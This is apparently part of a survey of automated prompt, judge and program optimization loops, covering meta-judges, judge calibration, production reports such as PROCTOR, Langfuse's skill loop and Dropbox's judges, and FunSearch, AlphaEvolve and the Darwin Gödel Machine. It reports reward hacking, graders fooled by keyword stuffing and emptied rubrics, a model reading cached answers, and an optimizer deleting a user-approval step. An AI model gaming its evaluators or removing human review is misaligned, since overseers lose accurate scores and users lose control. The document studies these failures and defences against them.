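*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization, a method that revises the judge's rubric during the task model's training but keeps the judge's weights fixed. A small task model, Qwen2-1.5B, learns by reinforcement from the scores of a much larger judge. At regular intervals, a meta-judge receives a sample of tasks, answers and scores, along with the current rubric and any reference solutions. It looks for scoring mistakes and for loopholes that the task model is exploiting, drafts a revised rubric for each sampled answer, and merges the drafts into one. In the essay-writing experiment, the meta-judge revised the rubric 40 times during a single pass through the training data.

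The comparison models trained against fixed rubrics. One was the simple rubric that Meta Policy Optimization starts from, one came from experts in essay scoring, and one had been tuned in advance with GPT-4o. GPT-4o compared the essays in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each essay column below is a separate tournament, so ratings are comparable only within a column. The last two columns show percent accuracy against known answers, with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

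| Rubric used in training | Essays, 32B judge | Essays, 72B judge | Ethics | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 794 | 889 | 33.8 | 17.9 |
| Simple, fixed | 984 | 1111 | 63.8 | 48.8 |
| Expert, fixed | 1084 | 706 | – | – |
| Tuned with GPT-4o, then fixed | 970 | 1050 | 58.7 | 49.3 |
| Revised during training | 1168 | 1244 | 68.6 | 50.4 |

The 706 resulted from reward hacking. With the expert rubric and the larger judge, the task model learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity", and the judge still often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs failed the same way. Models trained with the evolving rubric also sometimes produced titles without essays, or answers in Chinese, but the meta-judge detected these failures and changed the rubric, whereas a fixed rubric leaves a loophole open for the rest of the run.

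The rubric also became stricter as it evolved. When Kim and colleagues scored the same 1,000 essays with early and late versions, the late versions gave lower scores. The opposite happened with the judge in Meta-Rewarding, perhaps because Kim and colleagues' meta-judge looked for flaws in the scoring instead of choosing between finished judgments. Their meta-judge also had fixed weights, so it couldn't pick up new biases from training.

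The ethics result is the best evidence that the revisions improved more than GPT-4o's ratings of the essays. The task was to decide who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes, and the training scores came only from the judge's ratings of the reasoning. Accuracy, measured against an online community's verdicts, was still 4.8 points higher than with the fixed simple rubric. One verdict is more common than the other, so part of the gain could come from choosing it more often. On math, where half the training scores came from an answer key, the 1.6-point difference is within sampling error.

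In a summarization test, the best model depended on the final judge. The model trained with the evolving rubric produced summaries that overlapped most with those written by people, but GPT-4o rated the model trained on the rubric GPT-4o had helped write higher. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own criteria, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, self-preference can extend beyond a judge's own outputs to outputs that follow its rubric.

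They also varied the size of the two models. Enlarging the judge from 32 to 72 billion parameters added 12 or 32 Elo points, depending on the meta-judge, while enlarging the meta-judge added 32 or 52. They concluded that the judge's size mattered most, but these ratings suggest the opposite. The differences between single training runs are small, but they leave open the possibility that a stronger model helps more when it revises a rubric than when it uses one.

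### Learning from contradictory verdicts

Learning While Evaluating, the method in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, changes only prompts and uses no labels. The judge writes its criteria from a meta prompt, which the full version of the method revises after every batch of four cases. The full version costs about 11 times as much as ordinary judging.

A cheaper version first judges every pair of answers in both orders with an ordinary fixed prompt. If the same answer wins both times, it keeps the verdict. If the winner changes with the order, at least one verdict must be wrong, and only these pairs go through the learning procedure. This version costs 3.9 times as much as ordinary judging, including the second pass.

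The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers to a question about an image. They counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right with the answers shown in both orders.

| Percentage of pairs | VL-RewardBench, fixed prompt | VL-RewardBench, selective learning | Multimodal RewardBench, fixed prompt | Multimodal RewardBench, selective learning |
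|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 52.9 | 64.8 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| Wrong in both orders | 27.2 | 29.2 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Verdict depends on order | 19.9 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 5.3 |

Most of the contradictory verdicts became correct, and revising the meta prompt seems to be part of the reason. Criteria written for each example from an unchanging meta prompt scored 52.9% and 74.2%, no better than the fixed prompt. But the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, calculated from the reported accuracy and consistency, rose by about 2 points on each benchmark. The method never revisits verdicts that are consistently wrong, and it turns some contradictory ones into consistent mistakes. A developer who measured only consistency, which rose from 80% to 94% on VL-RewardBench, could easily overestimate the improvement.

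The gain depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge at the start, improved from 69.6% to 74.4% on VL-RewardBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 32.7% to 64.8%, mainly because its verdict had changed with the order of the answers in about half the cases, leaving far more to correct. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B judged competently with a fixed prompt but often failed to write valid evaluation prompts once the meta prompt started to change. Apparently, a model needs some minimum skill to run this procedure, and above that minimum, better judges gain less from it.

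### Recalibrating a judge against human scores

A judge that agrees with people at deployment may agree less later, as users start to ask for different things. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) treat this as a maintenance problem in *PromptOps*. Their system records the gap between the judge's scores and human scores, uses it to decide when the judge needs a new prompt, and then runs an optimizer on recent cases. This process follows the basic loop, with the judge as the task model and human scores as the answer key.

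One of their optimizers rewrites only the rubric. GPT-5.4 reads a limited number of recent cases and drafts 12 rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one. The system tests all 12 and the current rubric on the same examples and keeps the best one. Other optimizers include GEPA and methods that choose which scored examples to show the judge.

The judges rated 500 turns from customer-service conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization on a scale from 1 to 5. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores to simulate a change in use. The table shows the percentage by which the judge's average error was smaller than the original prompt's, for one of the three kinds of change they tested. Each figure is the median of three runs.

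| Judge and optimizer | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rubric rewriting | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA plus chosen examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples (SIMBA) | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |

All 12 combinations of judge and optimizer that Kleinkop and colleagues tested ended ahead of the original prompt, but most didn't regain their earlier lead. Just after the change, some revised prompts did worse than the original. The rewritten rubrics were probably fitted too closely to the scores that were common before the change, although the experiment doesn't prove this.

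Revising sooner lowered the final overall error of rubric rewriting from 0.53 on a fixed schedule to 0.47 when the system started a revision as soon as the average error over 20 cases reached 0.4 points. Triggering revisions by error requires an immediate human score for every case, which the experiment supplied from existing labels. In practice, people score few cases and often disagree, and calibration can take many attempts, such as the six rounds one company needed.

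### Asking the judge to explain its errors

An optimizer that revises a judge's prompt is usually given the judge's scores alongside human scores. It could also prompt the judge to explain what went wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether prompting the judge this way works better, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer.

The judge rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. The researchers gave it a deliberately bad rubric. For example, the rubric asked for both thoroughness and brevity, and it described helpfulness even when the judge was supposed to rate something else. In each of five rounds, the judge rated ten examples and Opus revised the rubric. In one version, Opus saw the examples with the judge's scores and the human scores. In the other, it saw only how many ratings were right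 and the judge's account of its mistakes, which the judge wrote after seeing the human scores. Neither version gave Opus both kinds of feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the judge's account to the examples would help. The judge then used the final rubric to rate 75 held-out answers.

For all six ordinary models tested as judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, the judge's own account led to worse rubrics than the scored examples did. The judges blamed conflicts in the rubric that had not affected their scores, and Opus fixed the wrong problem. This fits the paper's main finding that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. In one test, adding a misleading sentence to a math problem changed the answers of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in at least nine of ten tries, but both predicted it would make no difference.

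Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models to predict their own behaviour, using 13 training recipes for each. With the best recipe for each model, the judge's account became more useful than the scored examples. But they defined the best recipe as the one with the largest advantage for self-reports on the test items, which biases the reported advantage upward. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing because the advantage also appeared in the average over all 13 recipes.

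One example, in which GPT-OSS-20B rates verbosity, shows why the comparison can be misleading. The figures are average squared errors on the held-out answers, so lower is better.

| Judge | Opus saw scored examples | Opus saw the judge's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Trained to predict itself | 2.800 | 0.613 |

The trained judge's account was far more useful than scored examples for the same judge, mostly because Opus, when working from examples, didn't fix a misunderstanding about which end of the scale meant "verbose". The ordinary judge with plain scored examples still had the lowest error of the four. These results come from a single run, and Zeng and colleagues describe the effects overall as small and dependent on the setting.

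### Does a meta-judge need a judge of its own?

All designs with a meta-judge face the same objection. If a judge is too unreliable to use unsupervised, a meta-judge built from a similar model is probably unreliable too and needs a judge of its own, and so on.

One reply is that comparing two judgments is easier than making one, so the meta-judge can be more reliable than the judge even if they are the same model. In fact, it doesn't even have to be more reliable. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a*, and a meta-judge chooses between two independent judgments. When exactly one of them is right, the meta-judge picks it with probability *m*. The chosen judgment is then right with probability

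*a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*m*,

which is greater than *a* whenever *m* is above one half. A judge that is right 70% of the time would improve to 74% with a meta-judge that is right in only 60% of the contested cases. The regress can therefore stop at a meta-judge that is only slightly better than chance.

This reply depends on two assumptions that Meta-Rewarding gives reason to doubt. The first is that the judgments are independent. Two judgments from the same model with the same prompt will often share a mistake, and choosing between them can't correct it. The second is that *m* stays above one half as training continues. By the second round, the meta-judge almost always chose the higher score, which is the right choice only when the judge has scored too low. Comparison adds no information from outside the model, so the process would not reveal a fall in *m*.

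Consistency checks can find errors without labels, however poor the judge is, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right. But they find only some errors. They don't show which verdict is wrong, and they miss errors that the judge makes every time. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1 with a fixed prompt was wrong in both orders of the responses more often than it contradicted itself.

Other designs reward a judgment for its effects:

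- *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a model to write criteria for each question. The criteria earn a reward if a small fixed judge, with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, then ranks two answers correctly. The pairs come from the task model's own outputs and not from human labels, so "correctly" is only as reliable as the method that builds them.
- *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* rewards a criticism if it helps another copy of the model improve its solution. There is no ground truth here either, so the regress returns as the question of what counts as an improvement.
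- *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains the judge alongside the task model, but filters the judge's scores for consistency with outcomes first. This does bring in outside information on tasks where the outcome can be checked.

Developers can also replace the judge with a program, whose code people can inspect and test. On tasks where no program or answer key can capture what matters, people usually have to make the final judgment. Human labels contain information about what people want that the model may lack, and they can expose mistakes that the judge and meta-judge share. For this to work, the labels have to cover the loop's current outputs. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of outputs may stop being informative as training changes the task model.

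### People change their criteria too

Human labels are not a fully stable standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create graders. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several possible graders for each (judge prompts or Python functions), and asks the developer to grade some outputs by hand. It then selects the graders whose results best match the developer's grades.

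*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also changes their criteria, which it calls criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance. Someone who grades summaries of medical reports, for example, might not think to penalize a missing dosage until a summary leaves one out.

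Criteria drift is a particular problem for a loop because each new prompt can produce kinds of output that nobody has graded before. It also makes a judge's error rate harder to interpret, because a drop in agreement with human scores could mean that the judge is handling new cases badly or that the people have changed their criteria. Recalibrating the judge is the right response either way, but if the criteria have changed, the developer first has to regrade the old examples. Otherwise the optimizer will fit the judge to a mixture of old and new criteria, and a held-out set with the same mixture of labels won't reveal the problem.

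## Field reports from loops run in production

In production, a loop's score can be wrong even when the judge works as intended. The labels may be wrong, the code that reads the judge's output may have a bug, or the task model may have access to files it shouldn't see. Vansh Wahi describes all three problems in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an account of several months spent running prompt-optimization loops in 2026. The loops used ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, nine on contract review and compliance and one on code quality. Wahi lists eleven ways the evaluation failed and describes PROCTOR, the system that came out of the experience.

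### How PROCTOR divides the work

PROCTOR gives each part of the loop different permissions:

- The critic reads the current prompt and the failed cases and diagnoses what went wrong. It may not suggest new wording.
- The optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small patch to the prompt. It can't run tests or apply the patch.
- The auditor, another language model, grades the text of the patch. It checks, for example, whether a new rule is general or just memorizes one case.
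- The orchestrator is the only part with tools. It runs the tests and applies approved patches.

Before the auditor sees a patch, the orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. It normally rejects any patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits, tells the task model to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The auditor can't overrule these rejections. If a patch passes both stages, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the selection cases and keeps it unless the pass rate falls. This is greedy acceptance, except that it also keeps patches that leave the pass rate unchanged.

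The limits on edits are less strict than they look. In a follow-up paper, Wahi notes that one edit can replace a large block of text and that many small edits can add up over a long run.

In about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were patches that the auditor had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only rerunning the tests revealed these drops. Three patches told the task model to use tools, and two added too many examples. The optimizer's instructions allowed three examples but the check allowed only one, so a patch could follow the instructions and still be rejected. The count also includes the emptied rubric described below, which the automatic gate had accepted, so 13 overstates what the safeguards caught.

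Testing used most of the tokens, the word fragments that models process. In one run on 100 cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the critic, optimizer and auditor used about 15,000.

### Four failures, step by step

The emptied rubric came from an early loop that tuned the code-quality judge. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge wrote free-form text without the expected score fields. The code that read this text hit an error and silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every quality. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, which were on average further from the reference scores than a constant 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The loop promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

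Giving every project the same score can produce a smaller average error than using a judge. In a made-up example, people give three projects 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, so the judge is off by 1.33 points on average. Giving every project a 3 reduces the error to 0.67, but nobody could use those scores to tell a good project from a bad one.

The wrong label came from software that converted reviewers' feedback into an answer key. The software marked a contract as compliant whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The task model correctly reported that one contract marked this way lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge, following the answer key, counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to prevent the false alarm. The score improved while the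 task model got worse at its job. A more accurate judge wouldn't have helped, because the judge had applied the answer key correctly.

The third failure is the keyword stuffing mentioned earlier, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. The judge compared the task model's explanation of a violation with a human reviewer's. It gave too much weight to certain standard terms and had failed a correct explanation for leaving one out. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of these terms. Some explanations that now passed may have been sound before the change. None of the suites has a size that could produce both percentages, so the judge probably scored different numbers of explanations before and after the change.

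In the fourth failure, the task model could read cached answers. It scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% after Wahi removed the cached answers and the model's access to files. Its perfect scores on five other suites also fell, to between 35.3% and 88.9%. A loop can't improve a prompt when every case passes, because it has no failures to diagnose.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

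The code-quality judge was too lenient. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released the memory it used and a human expert had given it 1. Wahi tried to correct this over six rounds, comparing the judge's scores with reference scores for 54 code directories. The exact matches below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
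|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in user-interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it didn't alter the rubric. A language model writes its output in order, so a judge that gives the score first can only justify it afterwards. Wahi concludes that constraining the form of a judge's output works better than giving the judge more advice.

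The evidence for this is weak. Round 6 had five more exact matches than round 5 and three more than the original. Even if no directory had changed from a match to a mismatch, McNemar's test would give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.25, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop in average error makes a real improvement more plausible, but each round was run only once.

The reference scores are also a problem, because most of the table measures agreement with another model. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 directories. That model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to within 0.3 points of the experts on average.

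This also complicates Wahi's example of overfitting. With a prompt tuned on 15 directories, the judge matched 80% of their human scores but only 51.9% of the scores on the full set. If these were the same 15 directories that the experts scored, which seems likely, the judge matched 12 of the 15 human scores and 16 of the 39 model-generated ones. Some of the gap could then come from differences between the human and model-generated scores.

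### Held-out cases and canaries

PROCTOR splits a suite into selection and held-out cases once, before optimization starts. The critic, optimizer and auditor never receive the held-out cases, and the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on them. Suites with fewer than 20 cases don't get a held-out set, so seven of the ten suites have none.

On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 selection cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim that the improvement generalizes. However, 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by one case. The held-out set is also larger than the maximum of eight cases in Wahi's specification.

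A canary is a test case with a deliberately wrong reference answer, so no honest analysis can pass it. The idea came from an accidental error in the answer key for one contract case, which treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The runs with access to cached answers passed this case, which exposed the leak. PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an audit.

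Wahi cautions in a follow-up paper that passing a canary doesn't prove cheating, because an ambiguous case or an unrelated bug can have the same effect. Wahi also recommends keeping canaries out of the main score, because an optimizer might otherwise try to "fix" the failed canary, as happened with the tax label. Canaries would not have caught the other three failures, since none involved leaked answers.

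Wahi used one family of models and mostly single runs. The company's systems aren't public, so nobody else can reproduce the figures. The paper doesn't compare PROCTOR with a simpler loop, and it leaves the size of PROCTOR's improvements to a companion paper. It explains the failures well, but how often they occur and how much each safeguard helps are still unknown.

### Mechanical checks can also mislead a loop

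PROCTOR gives mechanical checks more authority than a model's opinion, but an optimizer can exploit these checks too. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) describes a loop that did. Langfuse makes prompt-management software, and its team wanted to improve a document that tells a coding agent how to move a customer's prompts into that software. Half the score came from static checks of the resulting code, 30% from the share of prompts moved, and 20% from how few steps the agent took.

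After 14 experiments on six test projects, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824. The largest gain came from deleting the step in which the user approves the plan. The test environment had no user, so the agent had been waiting for an approval that never came. Without this step, correctness on three test projects rose from 0 to 1, but real customers lost the chance to review changes to their code. The optimizer also deleted instructions for two useful features that none of the tests covered.

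Some of the other changes were useful. The optimizer made a warning about a common formatting mistake more prominent and told the agent to list every prompt before editing any code. Langfuse kept the changes its team judged useful and discarded the rest.

### Improving a judge and then an agent at Dropbox

Dropbox used human labels to improve its judges before using judges to improve other prompts. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a judge that rates a document's relevance to a search from 1 to 5. Dropbox wanted to replace OpenAI's o3 with the cheaper model gpt-oss-120b, but its o3 prompt worked less well on that model. GEPA rewrote the prompt using human ratings and explanations, and the normalized squared error fell from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale of 0 to 100. If 100 stands for the largest possible error of four points, the typical error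 fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 points.

The optimizer took shortcuts here too, copying usernames and phrases from the examples into the prompt and sometimes changing the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added instructions forbidding both. They also counted unreadable output as completely wrong, which avoids the problem that let PROCTOR's emptied rubric win.

That rule can make a formatting improvement look like better judgment, though. With the smaller model gemma-3-12b, optimization reduced unreadable responses from 358 to 9 out of 856, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. If each unreadable response counted as an error of 100, the average error among readable responses rose from about 9 to 16. The optimized prompt made the judge much more usable but may not have made its ratings more accurate. Wang and Meyerzon decided that this model was too weak for their most demanding uses.

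The team allowed only small changes to the o3 judge, which many systems already relied on. People explained the judge's mistakes, the team turned these explanations into one-line rules, and the optimizer chose which rules to add.

Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, describe the next stage, in which calibrated judges guided changes to the prompt of Dropbox's chat agent. GEPA tested each new prompt by replaying past internal chats. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. Responses also became 9.8% shorter on average, so longer answers don't explain the gains. Jumani and Meyerzon tested the gains for statistical significance, but they give no sample sizes and don't say whether people or the judges counted the incomplete answers. If the judges did, the agent may have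 learned to satisfy them without giving more complete answers.

### Improving a chatbot with live tests

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from a loop that chose the winning prompt by testing it on users rather than by a judge's score. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimized the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, several agents analyzed recent conversations and proposed new prompts, which clinicians reviewed. The company then randomly assigned users to the current prompt or a new one for about 48 hours and compared how many in each group came back the next day.

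Seven of the eight cycles produced a new prompt, although only two of the improvements were clear on their own. Multiplying the measured gains together gives a 29.4% increase in next-day retention. Zhu and colleagues recognized that the winner's curse inflates this figure, so they adjusted each gain:

adjusted gain = μ + *b*(measured gain − μ), where *b* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

Here μ is the average effect of all 19 candidates (1.02%), τ is the estimated spread of their true effects (1.88 points), and *s* is the standard error of the individual measurement. In the last cycle, the measured gain was 6.53% and *s* was 3.07 points, so *b* was 0.27 and the adjusted gain was 2.53%. Over all eight cycles, the adjusted gain was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

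Retention is an imperfect measure of whether a mental-health chatbot helps people. Users might return because it flatters them, for instance. One candidate prompt in the fourth cycle had acceptable retention but gave sycophantic replies in 13.8% of messages, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. A separate check blocked the candidate. Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that people who use Ash more tend to improve more, but people who are already improving may be more likely to keep using it.

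The company didn't keep a group of users on the original prompt throughout, so the total is an estimate built from eight short comparisons. It is also unclear how much the elaborate analysis contributed, because on three benchmarks with known answers, SAGE scored within 1.2 points of a simpler optimizer that was given only the current prompt and a summary of its errors.

### What field reports can establish

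One well-documented case is enough to show that a loop can fail, but showing that a loop causes improvement takes a comparison, which companies often have reasons not to run. In *SAGE*, for example, the company refused to leave users on a prompt it believed was worse. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes a loop for improving search rankings, the platform did run a live test, but the test combined many changes at once, so nobody could determine how much the loop's changes had contributed.

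Field reports can't show how often these loops succeed either, because companies choose what to publish. DSPy's list of production users includes only companies that shared their work publicly or agreed to appear. Wahi's catalogue is biased in the opposite direction because it was meant to collect failures.

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* reports that using a stronger model to diagnose failures improved the results more than any other single change, including changes to the task model. However, this is a product announcement, and it gives no figures for the claim. If this is right, a stronger model can improve the loop itself. Hu and Tang, by contrast, found that stronger optimizers barely increased the share of useful later rewrites, though they tested only small models.

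## Searches that produce programs and score them by running them

A loop doesn't need a judge if its output is a program and a computer can measure what the program does. The optimizer writes code, an evaluator runs it, and the result becomes the score. This avoids a judge's leniency and its preference for certain wording. But an evaluator can measure the wrong thing, and a search that tries thousands of programs has many chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

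### From grammars to language models

Program synthesis means automatically generating code that meets a specification, such as a set of input-output examples or a logical formula. Many older methods search over a formal grammar, a set of rules that builds every permitted expression out of smaller ones. A grammar with three basic values (x, y and 1) and two operations (addition and multiplication) allows 18 expressions with one operation, almost a million with five and about three trillion with ten. A search that tries expressions in order of size will eventually find the shortest solution if the grammar contains one, but because the number of expressions grows so fast, it only works in practice for short programs.

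Language models generate code that resembles what people have written, so they can produce hundreds of lines in an ordinary programming language. Unlike exhaustive enumeration, however, they aren't guaranteed to find the right program, and their failure to find one doesn't show that none exists. Some methods combine the two approaches. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model's suggestions guide a grammar-based search and improve on plain enumeration.

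### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*. For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 possible lists, which can form far too many collections to try them all.

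1. A person writes an evaluator, which checks a collection and returns its size, and a skeleton, which adds lists in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The search changes only the function that assigns priorities. At first, this function gives every list the same priority.
2. FunSearch picks two programs from its database, favouring short ones with high scores.
3. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, and a language model writes version 2.
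4. The evaluator runs the new function. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The database consists of separate groups, or islands, which keep the search from settling on one idea too early. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving one.
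6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, with about a million model samples in the published experiments.

For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. The skeleton never builds an invalid set, so a bad priority function can only make the set smaller. In a related problem, the researchers saw from the code that one discovered function treated the positions in a list almost interchangeably, and they used this symmetry to improve on the first search's result.

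### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions of up to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. It uses stronger models, gives them more information, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

1. A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts of the code that may change.
2. AlphaEvolve samples a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
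3. It builds a prompt from their code, scores and outputs. Some of the instructions in the prompt can come from a model too, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.
4. A model proposes edits to the parent, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy tests first, and on harder ones only if it does well.
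6. The program enters the database with its scores. The database favours high scores but also preserves variety.

The ordinary way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer that works for both complex numbers and blocks of larger matrices, until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The saving compounds when the blocks are split into smaller blocks, so multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

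AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, making 15 successive changes to the starting code. To make sure the result was exact rather than approximate, the evaluator rounded every number in it to the nearest whole or half number.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to the agent that writes the code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a system that changes its own code only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on coding tasks.

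Their system starts with one agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model, o1, reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

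An agent with success rate α and *n* working offspring becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

The first factor raises the weight of agents that solve more tasks, and the second raises the weight of agents with fewer offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27.

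The table shows what percentage of tasks the best agent after 80 rounds solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. The first agent solved 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 14.0% on Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
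| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row comes closest to a test of recursive self-improvement. Letting improved agents make the next changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. However, although both versions ran for the same number of rounds, the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the run without self-improvement about $10,000. The scores are also too high, for the reason Hu and Tang's theory gives. The Polyglot gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which includes those 50.

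The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because a change that makes later improvements easier may not raise the score right away. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a human-written procedure to turn failure logs into a proposed change, and its agents can't edit that procedure. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure part of the program that agents can edit. The new system made similar gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older one performed poorly without customization. An improvement procedure that evolved on those two tasks then produced better agents for grading math solutions. This is evidence that a loop can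 get better at improving agents while its model stays the same, but the researchers caution that it doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Current results, and how much the search contributes

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two, often in fields they didn't specialize in.

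Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists practical uses of the system. In one, it improved a neural network for planning power flow, which then found workable solutions in over 88% of cases instead of 14%. In another, it cut a storage system's unnecessary writing of data by 20%. The company selected these successes and gives no count of failures. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026). The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

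It is less clear how much of this success comes from evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's math problems. Asking the model for independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have decided some of these comparisons.

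Novikov and colleagues, in contrast, found that AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tested when it always started from the same program. One was the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the $20 searches got past 438. So building on earlier programs or spending more probably does matter on hard problems.

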